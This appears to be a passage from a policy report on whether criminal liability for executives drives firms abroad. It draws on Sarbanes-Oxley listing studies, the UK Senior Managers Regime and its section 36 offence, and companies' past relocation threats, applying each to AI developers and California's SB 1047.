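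Section 906 of the Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its periodic financial reports. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. For wilful violations, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million. Both penalties require knowledge, so an executive who signs in good faith does not commit this offence even if the accounts are wrong.

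Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, which are the checks it uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Auditors also have to test these controls. Both requirements cost money, even at an honest company.

Congress gave foreign companies no general exemption from Sarbanes-Oxley. The Act applied to all those that had to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, including every foreign company listed on a US exchange. Foreign companies could avoid the Act by selling shares privately to large investors or having them traded off the exchanges.

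The SEC did give foreign companies more time to comply with section 404. According to Piotroski and Srinivasan's *Regulation and Bonding* (2008), large American companies had to comply for financial years ending after 15 November 2004, larger foreign companies for those ending after 15 July 2006, and the smallest foreign companies a year later. The SEC did not postpone the certification offence, so foreign executives faced its prison terms about four years before their companies had to comply with section 404's audit rule.

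### The claim that New York was losing business

In January 2007 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer released a report they had commissioned from the consultancy McKinsey. It warned that New York could lose its position as the world's financial capital in as little as ten years. One of McKinsey's three main causes was American regulation, particularly Sarbanes-Oxley, CBS News reported. Bloomberg and Schumer wanted to ease the Act further than the SEC had recently proposed, according to Taipei Times (2007). The Treasury secretary, the head of the New York Stock Exchange and the US Chamber of Commerce had made similar complaints in the previous six months. McKinsey also sought concessions for smaller and foreign companies, according to The Independent's *Stringent laws mean Wall Street 'could lose its edge'*.

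The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation had published an interim report on the same theme in November 2006. The D&O Diary's *The Bloomberg/Schumer Report on U.S. Capital Market Competitiveness* (2007) described the two reports as similar but different in tone and substance. Piotroski and Srinivasan cite the committee's report as an example of concern about small companies. If small companies could not afford to list, venture capitalists would have fewer chances to sell their stakes. Companies might also turn to markets with weaker disclosure rules, where small investors would find it harder to buy their shares.

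There was some evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley drove companies to list abroad. Only one of the world's 24 largest initial public offerings in 2005 was registered in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The London Stock Exchange surveyed 80 companies, and 90% of those that had considered the United States said that Sarbanes-Oxley made London more attractive. But the exchange was using the Act to advertise itself, and it surveyed only companies that had already listed in London. Executives also complained that fear of personal liability was making companies too cautious, but their complaints don't show that companies listed elsewhere because of the Act.

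### Listings fell in London too

Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2007), in *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets?*, compiled a record of foreign listings in the United States and London from 1990 to 2005. London had two markets: the Main Market for established companies, and the Alternative Investment Market (AIM), a junior market with much looser rules. The year-end totals were:

| Year | US exchanges | London Main Market | AIM |
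|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 851 | 489 | 18 |
| 2000 | 960 | 485 | 29 |
| 2001 | 950 | 444 | 44 |
| 2003 | 881 | 375 | 70 |
| 2005 | 866 | 327 | 242 |

The 1998 figure for AIM is uncertain because the paper gives 21 and 4 in different parts of its text and 18 in its annual table. The 18 is more plausible than the 4, since the table has 12 for 1997 and 20 for 1999.

Between the end of 2001 and the end of 2005, foreign listings fell by 9% on US exchanges and by 26% on London's Main Market. If large companies had been leaving US exchanges for London because of Sarbanes-Oxley, the Main Market should have gained listings. The timing doesn't fit well either, because new foreign listings on US exchanges had already dropped from 164 in 2000 to 70 in 2001, the year before Congress passed the Act. They fell further, to 38 in 2003, and then recovered to around 60 a year.

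London's growth came entirely from AIM, and most of AIM's new companies were tiny. The median newcomer had assets of $11.5 million, compared with about $655 million for foreign companies joining US exchanges. None of the companies that joined the New York Stock Exchange was as small as the median AIM newcomer, and only 5.5% of those that joined Nasdaq were. AIM set no minimum size and did not vet admission documents in advance. Most of its new companies would probably not have listed in New York even without the Act.

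Totals can still mislead, because the kinds of companies seeking a listing change over time. Doidge and colleagues therefore estimated how a company's size, growth, debt, ownership, industry and home country affected its chance of having a US listing between 1990 and 2001. They used these estimates to predict how many of the companies that existed after the Act would have a US listing. If the Act had deterred companies, there should have been fewer listings than predicted, but there were more. In 2002, 343 of the 4,738 companies in the sample had a US exchange listing, about 166 more than predicted. London's Main Market had fewer listings than predicted.

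This result depends on which years are used to predict listings. Using 1997–2001 instead, US listings fell short of the prediction by 0.98 percentage points in 2004 and 1.97 points in 2005. In a sample of around 4,700 companies, the 2005 shortfall would be roughly 90 listings. Those predictions may be too high, because 1997–2001 included the stock market boom, when companies were unusually keen to list. The shortfall in London was larger, which suggests that something other than an American law was reducing listings in both cities. The Act may have added to the fall in New York, but these estimates can't show by how much.

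Other researchers raised a more serious problem. Foreign companies found it very hard to end their registration with the SEC, and leaving the exchange did not release them from it. Some of the 343 companies may have wanted to leave but been unable to. A revision of the paper repeated the test on new listings alone, since no company is forced to take one on. Stulz reports in *Has SOX Made New York Less Competitive in Global Markets?* that this test also found no shortfall.

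Both tests use London for comparison, so they provide little evidence about companies that went to other cities. Piotroski and Srinivasan list the rise of regional exchanges as another possible reason for New York's decline. The Council on Foreign Relations expected initial public offerings in 2007 to raise more money in Hong Kong than in either New York or London. A Chinese company that chose Hong Kong over New York might have done so because of Sarbanes-Oxley, or because Hong Kong investors could by then supply the money it needed.

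### Why a strict law can attract companies

Companies may accept a strict law because it makes investors trust them. In many countries a controlling shareholder, such as a founding family, can enrich itself at the expense of the other investors. Those investors know this, so they pay less for the shares. A company that lists in New York submits to American disclosure rules, SEC oversight and the risk of shareholder lawsuits. The controlling shareholder then has fewer opportunities to take money from the company but can raise capital on better terms. John Coffee and René Stulz developed this explanation and called it bonding. It implies that a stricter law could make New York more attractive to some companies.

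Doidge and colleagues looked for the value of bonding in share prices. They used Tobin's q, which compares what investors think a company is worth with the value of its assets in its accounts:

q = (A − B + M) / A

Here A is the book value of the company's assets, B the book value of its shareholders' equity, and M the market value of that equity. After adjusting for differences such as sales growth, industry and country, they found that in 1990–2001 foreign companies on US exchanges were worth an average of 17.5% more than companies without a cross-listing, and 14.3% more in 2002–2005. London listings brought no such premium in any year.

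The fall in the premium from 17.5% to 14.3% was not statistically significant, and a difference at least that large would appear by chance about half the time. But the test compared twelve annual figures with only four, so it could easily have missed a real decline of a few percentage points. For a company worth $3 billion without the listing, the measured fall would be about $96 million. The evidence shows that most of the premium survived the Act, but it doesn't rule out a meaningful loss.

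Luigi Zingales and Kate Litvak did find a loss. Zingales found that the premium fell after the Act, mainly for companies from countries that already protected small shareholders well. Litvak found the largest falls among companies that had disclosed the most before the Act. Both results make sense if bonding matters, because a company that investors already trust pays to comply with the new rules but gains little from them. Doidge and colleagues, using a different measure of legal protection, found no similar pattern. In a separate study of share prices, Litvak found that foreign companies listed in the United States lost value on news that the Act would apply to them. Investors evidently expected the Act to do those companies some harm, though they had not yet seen it in operation.

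Companies also raised much more money after listing in the US. Doidge and colleagues compared share sales in the three years before and after a cross-listing. The total rose from $29 billion to $151 billion for 530 companies that listed on US exchanges, and from $8 billion to nearly $13 billion for 119 that listed on London's Main Market. Companies often list because they already plan to sell shares, so the listing did not cause all of this increase. Even so, a company that avoided New York to escape the Act might have given up far more than it saved in compliance costs.

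Bonding works only if someone enforces the law. Piotroski and Srinivasan cite work by Jordan Siegel, who found that the SEC and small investors had not effectively enforced American law against foreign companies listed in the United States. If that remained true after 2002, the Act may have been a weaker guarantee to investors than the theory assumes. It would also have frightened foreign executives less, which would help explain why so few large companies stayed away.

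### Small companies did turn away

Doidge and colleagues restricted their main tests to companies with assets of at least $100 million in 1990 dollars, which excluded most of the companies least able to afford compliance. Piotroski and Srinivasan collected data on smaller companies by hand. They identified 1,503 foreign listings in the United States and London between June 1995 and June 2006, and used 1,021 of them to study how companies chose between the two.

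Their model estimated the probability that a company would choose a US exchange, given its size, profits, industry, auditor and home country, and conditions on each exchange. It also controlled for two trends that could be mistaken for effects of the Act. One was the number of foreign companies entering the United States through private sales and off-exchange trading, which the Act did not cover. If that number also fell, companies were probably losing interest in the United States for other reasons. The other was the number of domestic companies joining each exchange, which helped to separate AIM's general popularity from any tendency to list there to avoid Sarbanes-Oxley.

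After these adjustments, the average company was about 16% less likely to choose the United States after the Act. The effect depended heavily on size:

- Companies large enough for the New York Stock Exchange were no less likely to choose it over London's Main Market.
- Companies choosing between Nasdaq and the Main Market became about 1% more likely to choose Nasdaq.
- Companies choosing between Nasdaq and AIM became about 28% less likely to choose Nasdaq.

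The two research teams disagree about how many AIM companies could have listed on Nasdaq. Stulz reports that only 25% of 88 AIM companies met the Nasdaq criteria that he and his co-authors could check. Piotroski and Srinivasan found that 159 of 303 did, or 52%, and included only those in their comparison. Their estimate is probably better, because their sample is larger and they gathered data on small companies that commercial databases often miss. Even if the lower figure is right, a substantial minority of AIM companies could have chosen Nasdaq instead.

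Piotroski and Srinivasan also built a model from companies' listing choices before the Act to predict where each later company would list. Changes in the kinds of companies seeking a listing and in conditions on the exchanges accounted for nearly half of the fall in the American share of listings. The model could not explain the rest. About 90 companies, together worth about $36.5 billion, listed in London although the model predicted that they would choose the United States, and 80% of them went to AIM. They tended to be less profitable than the companies that did list in the United States, to come from developed countries and to use smaller audit firms. A smaller group, worth about $24.6 billion, chose the United States although the model predicted London. Nearly all of these companies came from emerging markets, where bonding should be most valuable.

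These totals are weak evidence of what the Act did, though they might suggest a net loss of $12 billion to American exchanges. The average AIM company in the full sample was worth only $87 million. At that size, the 70 or so that went to AIM would account for about $6 billion of the $36.5 billion. Even if they were twice as large, most of the total would come from the few companies that went to the Main Market. The main results show no shift among large companies, so the model may have predicted some of those companies' choices wrongly. The shift towards AIM is better evidence of an effect, but it involved much less money.

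Piotroski and Srinivasan are cautious about attributing the shift to Sarbanes-Oxley. The European Union was introducing common accounting standards at the same time, which made London listings cheaper for European companies, and AIM was marketing itself aggressively. Their study also leaves out companies that gave up on listing abroad or listed somewhere other than London or the United States. But the shift appeared among the small companies for which compliance was likely to be most expensive, and not among large ones, whereas a general loss of interest in the United States would probably have affected both.

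### Companies that were already listed

Some companies already subject to the Act tried to get out of it. Piotroski and Srinivasan summarise several studies that found more American companies going private or ending their SEC registration after 2002. Owners selling a company also became more likely to sell to a private buyer. A review by Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley concluded that the costs fell most heavily on small companies. An owner could escape much of the Act by taking the company off the public market, without moving its offices or staff out of the United States.

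Foreign companies left at a higher rate too. Marosi and Massoud counted 96 that ended their SEC registration between 2002 and 2005, compared with 22 in the previous twelve years. That was a rise from about 2 a year to 24, still a small number beside the nearly 900 foreign companies on US exchanges. Hostak and colleagues found that foreign companies that chose to leave their US exchange tended to be less well governed than similar companies that stayed. Their managers may have wanted to avoid scrutiny, the benefit to shareholders may not have justified the cost of compliance, or both.

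These counts probably understate how many foreign companies wanted to leave, because both of the main studies' samples end before March 2007, when the SEC made it easier for foreign companies to end their registration. The new-listings test avoids this problem for companies deciding whether to list in the United States, but not for those already listed there.

### Prison risk or audit costs

Congress imposed the prison terms and the audit rule in the same Act, and neither study separates their effects. Three patterns in the evidence suggest that audit costs mattered more.

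Company size is the most informative factor because it helps separate the effect of compliance costs from that of fear of prison. Complying with the same rules can take a large share of a small company's profits but very little of a large company's. Prison is equally bad for the chief executive of either. The head of a large company may even have more to fear, because he certifies accounts from dozens of subsidiaries that he cannot check himself. If fear of prison had driven the choice of exchange, large companies should have avoided New York too. Better lawyers and stronger controls may have reassured their executives, but that would mean they managed the risk without leaving.

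Audit costs also fit the dates better than prison terms do. The prison terms applied from 2002, but only 12 foreign companies joined AIM that year and 18 in 2003. Another 62 joined in 2004 and 114 in 2005, as large American companies began to comply with section 404 and foreign companies could see what they would face. AIM was also growing quickly for other reasons, so the dates alone are weak evidence.

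Finally, the offence may not have added much to an executive's legal risk. Piotroski and Srinivasan point out that prosecutors brought the Enron, Tyco and WorldCom cases under existing laws. A chief executive who knowingly signed false accounts already risked prison before 2002. In the exit condition, q_stay may have risen only slightly for an honest executive, who could keep it close to zero by checking the accounts and refusing to sign if something looked wrong. This is also the main reason to be cautious about the result. Sarbanes-Oxley shows that large companies tolerate a severe penalty when honest executives can easily avoid it, but not how they would react if even careful executives faced a serious chance of conviction.

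### What listings can tell us about AI developers

A foreign company could avoid the risk under section 906 entirely by choosing London, because the offence applied only to reports filed with the SEC. In the exit condition, q_leave was therefore zero for that offence, and C was small. Large companies still did not turn away from New York in measurable numbers, which is fairly strong evidence against the general claim that firms leave whenever a law threatens executives with prison. Both q_leave and C would probably be higher for a frontier developer.

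The evidence is weaker on whether executives would move a company at its shareholders' expense. Many of the foreign companies in these studies had a controlling shareholder, who would have borne much of the loss from giving up a US listing. A hired manager with few shares would have had less reason to avoid that loss.

The relevance of Sarbanes-Oxley also depends on the AI law being considered. Sarbanes-Oxley let companies continue their business as long as they reported it honestly, and Slabe's offence would also let a careful developer continue. A ban on superintelligence would not, so the companies that stayed in New York are a poor guide to how developers would respond to a ban.

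Bonding could also work for AI developers. Hospitals, banks and governments cannot easily check the safety of an AI system, so they might prefer to buy from a company whose executives answer to a strict criminal law. The premium for US listings makes this plausible but does not show that it would happen. Investors could compare the share prices of companies with and without a US listing, but it is much harder to observe what customers would pay for a developer's legal accountability. A ban would offer no such benefit, because a developer cannot use the law to win trust in a product it is not allowed to make.

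The losses among small companies are more directly relevant to AI. If an AI offence required expensive testing and record-keeping from every developer, the burden would be greatest for startups, which might set up abroad instead, as Ringe warned about the EU's AI Act. Shorter prison terms would do little to help a startup that could not afford to comply. Legislators could reduce the risk by applying the offence only to frontier developers or by making the required precautions depend on the size of the danger.

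Neither study tested the choice an American AI developer would face, because both excluded American companies from their models of where companies list. Piotroski and Srinivasan's raw list includes 43 American companies that joined AIM between 1995 and 2006, and 10 that joined the Main Market. Some may have been avoiding Sarbanes-Oxley, but the list doesn't give their reasons.

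## Whether personal accountability rules drove banks and bankers away

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the UK went further than Sarbanes-Oxley, whose prison terms an honest executive can easily avoid. The UK made senior bankers answerable for how well they ran their banks, and they could go to prison if their reckless decisions caused a bank to fail. An AI law might do something similar, since careful developers, like careful bankers, can misjudge risks.

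### How the Senior Managers Regime works

A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in banks in March 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the rules apply to a senior manager:

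1. The bank gives each of its most senior people named responsibilities, such as its finances or its technology, and records them in a written statement.
2. Before appointing someone, the bank checks their honesty, competence and financial soundness, and asks their employers of the past six years for references.
3. The bank applies to the regulators, who must approve the appointment before the person starts.
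4. Once in the job, the manager must take reasonable steps to keep that part of the business under control. This is known as the duty of responsibility. If the manager fails in it, the regulators can impose a fine or a ban.

Banks must also certify every year that staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs if they could do significant harm. About 139,000 people held these certificates in June 2025, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025). Neither breaching the duty of responsibility nor failing certification is punishable by prison.

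### The offence of causing a bank to fail

The threat of prison comes from a separate provision, section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*. The prosecution has to prove that the defendant:

- was a senior manager of a bank, building society or large investment firm incorporated in the UK;
- took or agreed to a decision about how the business was run, or failed to take steps to prevent one;
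- knew at the time that the decision might cause the institution to fail;
- behaved in a way that fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that position; and
- caused the failure through that decision.

The offence came into force on 7 March 2016. The maximum sentence is seven years in the Crown Court, or 12 months in a magistrates' court, according to the barrister Peter Doyle in *The Reckless Senior Banker*.

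Prosecutors would rarely have a chance to use the offence. An FCA document describes it as meant for circumstances like those that led to the failures of Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, two of the largest British banks to fail in the crisis. Even after such a failure, prosecutors would have to show that one person's decision had caused it. A lawyer writing in City AM's *Jail bankers for failure?* thought this so difficult that the risk of a successful prosecution was remote. The parliamentary commission had conceded that convictions would not be easy to secure, but wanted the offence to make senior bankers more careful.

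Prosecutors have probably never used section 36. The trial of a senior banker for causing a bank to fail would have been major news, and neither the PRA's 2020 evaluation nor the Treasury's April 2026 response to its consultation on the regime mentions the offence.

### The resignations of 2014

In October 2014, more than a year before the rules took effect, City AM's *HSBC boss Alan Thomson quits and bankers mutiny over jail threat* reported that top bankers were leaving the industry in protest. Thomson was a director of HSBC's British business. The Global Treasurer's *Banking mutiny as HSBC bosses quit over threat of prison* (2014) added that that business's deputy chairman, John Trueman, was threatening to follow. An anonymous senior banker predicted that the rules would "dilute the quality of bank boards" over time.

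Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked HSBC whether the reports were true. The bank's chairman, Douglas Flint, replied by letter that only Thomson had resigned, mainly because of the extra demands on his time. Thomson also had "some incremental concerns" about how the regime would apply to non-executive directors, who sit on a board without managing the company. Flint added that one director had strong concerns about increased liability, according to *Two HSBC directors expressed concern about threat of jail sentences*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. A chairman has reasons to play down a quarrel between his directors and the regulator, so Thomson may have been more worried than Flint's letter suggested. Even so, the best-known example of the exodus was a single resignation, and fear of the new rules was a secondary reason for it.

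Both newspapers also wrongly reported that senior staff at a failed bank would face prison unless they could prove their innocence. The plan to reverse the burden of proof concerned regulatory breaches. Out-Law News explained that the regulators would hold managers accountable for a breach in their area unless the managers could show that they had taken reasonable steps, and that the criminal offence was separate. The government dropped the reversed burden before it took effect, so a regulator now has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps. Experience since 2016 therefore can't show how bankers would have reacted to the rule they objected to most.

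The regulators also limited the regime to non-executives with particular oversight roles, such as the chairs of boards and audit committees. Bankers won two concessions while almost all of them stayed, much as the technology industry did over the perjury clause in California's SB 1047. Officials didn't seem especially afraid of losing them. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, suggested that senior bankers unhappy with the rules should resign, according to Out-Law News' *"Seismic shift" in approach to regulatory misconduct underway*.

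### Whether banks could still fill the jobs

The PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers in early 2020, and 120 replied. Of these, 83% said the regime had not made senior jobs difficult to fill. The other 20 or so may have had some trouble. A few firms found it hard to recruit heads of operations, whose responsibilities are very broad, or chief risk officers. A few others thought that fewer people were willing to become non-executive directors, because other industries offered similar posts without the regulatory exposure.

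Half the firms said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. The PRA also reported that managers' early nervousness had faded as they became familiar with the rules. In a separate survey by the Banking Standards Board, the share of bank staff who believed their senior leaders took responsibility when things went wrong rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. These results suggest most managers stayed and became more careful, which was the regime's purpose.

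The survey has weaknesses. Firms were answering questions from their own regulator, and the PRA advised caution in interpreting the results. Lindsay Reid's interviewees for *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* would discuss the regime only anonymously. Reid also pointed out that the survey covered less than 10% of the 1,500 or so regulated institutions, though 120 firms can give a fair picture if they are well chosen. The more serious problem is that the survey missed any banks and managers the regime had driven away. A bank that had left the UK would not have received the questionnaire, and the senior managers who answered had all accepted their jobs. The PRA acknowledged that it had too little data to say whether the regime deterred candidates from outside British finance.

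Approval figures give a rough check that doesn't depend on opinion. The PRA approved 1,146 senior appointments in the year to September 2020 and 1,130 in the financial year 2024–25, so banks and insurers were evidently still finding similar numbers of people the regulator would accept. The figures don't show how many candidates had turned the jobs down first, or whether the people who accepted were as good.

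Bankers may have stayed partly because they faced little risk even from the regulators. Between January 2016 and late 2020 the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, or about five a year, while its regime covered roughly 7,850 senior functions. The cases it had brought by then mostly concerned breaches of older rules. In 2023 a few respondents to a government call for evidence asked for more enforcement against senior managers because they thought the regime was a weak deterrent.

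### The complaints about competitiveness

That call for evidence also asked how the regime affected the UK's ability to compete with other financial centres. Just under a third of respondents saw no harm, and many of these thought high standards made the UK more attractive. More than half named ways the regime might do harm, but HM Treasury described their complaints as largely operational. A third of respondents complained about delays in approving senior managers, and almost a quarter mentioned the burden of certification.

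In response, the government and the regulators set out in July 2025 to halve the regime's burden on firms by cutting paperwork. The regulators changed their own rules first, and most of these changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). Larger changes need an Act of Parliament. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's programme, included a bill to make them, according to *PS26/6*, a note by the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars.

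The government's plans in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) would remove the certification rules from legislation and leave the regulators to design a lighter replacement. Banks could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval, but those managers would have the same duties as before. The government did not propose repealing the offence in section 36. It had given firms several chances to say what deterred people from working in the UK, and the summaries of their answers are mostly about forms, delays and pay rules. As with Sarbanes-Oxley, the burden of compliance seems to have troubled companies more than the threat of prison. Banks may also have judged that campaigning to repeal an unused offence would lose them public sympathy for no benefit.

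The only evidence in the responses that accountability itself puts people off came from several firms, which told the Treasury that it deterred international candidates, particularly Americans. The Treasury reported no figures from them, and they had an interest in lighter rules. They also blamed slow approvals and British rules that delay bankers' bonuses. But their answers are consistent with the PRA's finding that people already in British finance had adapted to the regime, while those in other industries knew it less well. A country with a new criminal law on AI might likewise find it harder to attract researchers from abroad than to keep the ones it has.

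### Why Brexit hides the effect

Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, about three months after the regime and the section 36 offence came into force. Banks that had served the whole EU from London then needed offices and licensed companies inside it, and they moved staff to places such as Dublin, Frankfurt and Paris. Any fall in London's banking jobs after 2016 could be due to Brexit, the new rules or both. Even a rise would not rule out an effect from either, because jobs might have grown faster without them.

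Comparing banks with insurers could partly solve this problem. Insurers had a similar accountability regime from 2016, but section 36 does not apply to them. If fear of prison drove people away, senior managers should have left banks at a higher rate than they left insurers after March 2016, or demanded larger pay rises. Brexit affected the two industries differently, so the comparison would need to focus on firms that did little business in the EU, such as building societies and insurers with mainly British customers.

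### How the rules spread abroad

By the end of 2020, Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore had adopted regimes that identify a bank's key decision-makers, and Ireland was preparing one. The PRA reported that Malaysia had also explored the idea. Respondents to the 2023 call for evidence said Singapore, Ireland and Australia had followed the British model, though HM Treasury considers the UK's version more extensive than most. Hong Kong's, for example, involves less annual re-certification.

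A banker who wanted to avoid named responsibilities therefore had fewer places to go each year. The spread of the rules reduced the advantage of leaving in the exit condition, without any international treaty. But the PRA's list does not include the United States, home to London's largest rival, New York. This is consistent with American candidates' reluctance to take British jobs, since they could avoid the regime by staying at home.

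The four places that adopted similar rules do not appear to have copied the criminal offence. The PRA's account of the foreign regimes mentions no equivalent of section 36. When the Treasury asked firms how the UK's sanctions compared with those in other financial centres, its summary of the replies covered only the amount of detail and the compliance burden. A banker who feared prison could therefore probably have escaped the offence by moving to any of the four. This makes the lack of any visible exodus slightly stronger evidence that the rules did not drive bankers away.

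Foreign governments copied the regime, and they might have been less willing to do so if they had seen it drive bankers out of London. This is weak evidence that the regime did little harm, because those governments had only a few years of experience to judge by and copied only the part without prison terms.

### What an unused offence can show

Section 36 shows how executives react to a long maximum sentence they are very unlikely to serve. Suppose a bank has a 0.5% chance of failing in any year, and one failure in ten leads to the conviction of a particular manager. He would face a 0.05% chance of conviction each year, or about 0.5% over a decade. At the seven-year maximum, his expected time in prison would be 13 days. Even if his dread of prison gave it a weight w of 10, he would treat the risk as equivalent to about four months in prison, and a banker's salary might well make up for that.

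An AI offence could carry a much higher risk of prison. An executive who kept training models after a ban, with a 10% chance of conviction and a 20-year sentence, would face an expected two years in prison. These figures are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic, because the section 36 offence requires a bank to collapse, while a developer could break a ban on any working day. The experience of British bankers is therefore a reasonable guide to an offence that punishes executives for recklessly causing a catastrophe, but we can learn almost nothing from it about a ban, or about any offence that prosecutors use regularly.

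Bankers complained most in 2014, when nobody knew how regulators would use their new powers, and calmed down once they saw how regulators used them. AI executives may do the same, so threats to leave made while a legislature is considering a bill are a poor guide to what people will do five years later. But bankers could become alarmed again after the first prosecution. If a British court ever jailed a banker under section 36, resignations and refused job offers over the following year would be better evidence of whether criminal liability drives bankers away than any survey so far.

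Better data could resolve some of this uncertainty without a trial. The PRA knows who holds each senior function and when they leave, so it could compare turnover at banks and insurers before and after 2016. Recruiters could report how many candidates refused covered jobs, why, and where they went instead. Researchers could check whether foreign banks restructured their British business. Section 36 covers only institutions incorporated in the UK, so a foreign bank could take its managers outside the offence by replacing its British subsidiary with a branch, without moving anyone out of London.

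## How often companies that threatened to relocate did so

In April 2015, six months after newspapers reported a mutiny among its directors, HSBC announced a review of whether to keep its headquarters in London. It had complained about the UK's levy on banks' balance sheets and the cost of post-crisis regulation. In July the government said it would cut the levy, and in February 2016 HSBC's board voted unanimously to stay. The directors had known since 2013 that recklessly causing a bank to fail would become an offence, and the offence came into force three weeks after the vote.

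A company that threatens to leave may intend to go or may want better terms, and its public statements sound much the same either way. The record of what companies did after earlier threats gives some idea of how seriously to take new ones.

### Withdrawing a product and moving a headquarters

"Leaving" a country can mean withdrawing a product or moving headquarters. A company that withdraws a product, usually from a foreign country, loses the revenue from it there but keeps its headquarters and staff in place, and it can return later. A company that moves its headquarters relocates its executives but normally keeps selling to the same customers.

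Withdrawal therefore gets a company out of most duties that depend on sales, which moving the headquarters does not.

| Company and place | Threat | Rule at issue | Outcome | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, mainland China, 2010 | Withdraw its censored search engine | Censorship | Google went through with it | Search, to a Hong Kong site |
| Facebook (now Meta), EU, 2020–22 | Withdraw Facebook and Instagram | Limits on sending personal data to the US | Stayed; a new EU–US agreement followed in 2023 | Nothing |
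| Google, Australia, 2021 | Withdraw search | Payments to news publishers | Stayed after the government amended its bill | Nothing |
| Meta, Canada, 2023 | Withdraw news | Payments to news publishers | Meta went through with it | News disappeared from Facebook and Instagram |
| OpenAI, EU, 2023 | Cease operating | Draft AI Act | Its chief executive backed down in two days | Nothing |
| HSBC, UK, 2015–16 | Move its headquarters | Bank levy and post-crisis rules | Stayed after the government cut the levy | Nothing |
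| Tesla, California, 2020 | Move its headquarters | A county's pandemic closure order | Moved to Texas in 2021 | Headquarters; the California factory stayed |
| Coinbase, US, 2023 | Relocate | Unclear rules for crypto companies | Stayed | Nothing, though it opened an extra exchange in Bermuda |
| AI developers, California, 2024 | Critics predicted departures | SB 1047 | The governor vetoed the bill | Nothing |
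| OpenAI, California, 2025 | Executives reportedly discussed leaving | The state's review of its restructuring | Agreed to keep its headquarters in California | Nothing |
| UBS, Switzerland, 2025–26 | Reportedly considered moving its headquarters | Higher capital requirements | Undecided at the end of 2025; UBS said it wanted to stay | Nothing by then |

Companies carried out two of the five threats to withdraw a product. Excluding UBS and the vetoed California bill, four of the cases about moving a headquarters have a settled outcome. Of those four companies, only Tesla moved, and it went to another American state.

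The two companies that withdrew gave up little and avoided the rules completely. China supplied a small share of Google's revenue. Once Google sent mainland users to its Hong Kong site, it no longer had to censor their results itself. Canada's law covered only platforms that carried news, so Meta avoided the payments by removing news and could still sell advertising to Canadians.

Facebook had far more to lose in Europe, which supplied about a quarter of its revenue. In 2020 one of its lawyers told a court that if regulators completely stopped its data transfers to the United States, it was "not clear how" the company could keep offering Facebook and Instagram in the EU, according to ITPro's *Why are AI innovators pushing so hard for regulation?*. Meta repeated the warning in its annual report in 2022. Regulators ordered it to stop the transfers in May 2023, but a new data agreement between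 the EU and the United States took effect before Meta had to comply.

Tesla is the best example for people who take relocation threats seriously. In May 2020 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he would move the headquarters out of California because a county there would not let his factory reopen, and he moved it to Austin the following year. By then Tesla was already building a large factory near Austin, so the county's order was at most one of his reasons. Tesla kept making cars at the Californian factory.

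### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in London that the EU's draft AI Act might require more than was technically possible. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Two days after the London event, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

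ITPro treated Altman's threat to leave the EU as a failed bluff and judged that such threats had a poor record against European regulators. That is a little unfair to Altman, who threatened to leave only if OpenAI could not comply. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and OpenAI still sells its products there, so presumably it could comply with the final version. The episode doesn't show what OpenAI would have done about a rule it could not meet.

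Altman was also talking about withdrawing from a foreign market. OpenAI would have kept its headquarters in San Francisco and lost access only to its European customers.

### The perjury clause in SB 1047

SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, is the only case in the table where opponents tied departure directly to prison. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". It also said that companies outside California would escape the bill, which created a "massive incentive" to move innovation out of the state. Chamber of Progress pointed out that perjury carried up to four years in prison.

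The bill's text was narrower. The version of 3 July, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required a developer to certify "under penalty of perjury" that it had complied with the bill's safety duties. It had to do this within 30 days of first releasing a model and every year while the model remained in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate, which had to describe:

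- the serious harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable;
- the risk that the developer's safety plan would fail to prevent them; and
- how the signing officer had checked that the company was complying.

The officer therefore did not have to promise that the model was safe, and could admit in the certificate that the safeguards might fail. Breaches of the safety duties themselves carried civil penalties.

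State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the jail claim a scare tactic. His open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), explained that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agreed and added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury because intent is hard to prove. An honest officer would have been in much the same position as a chief executive signing accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley.

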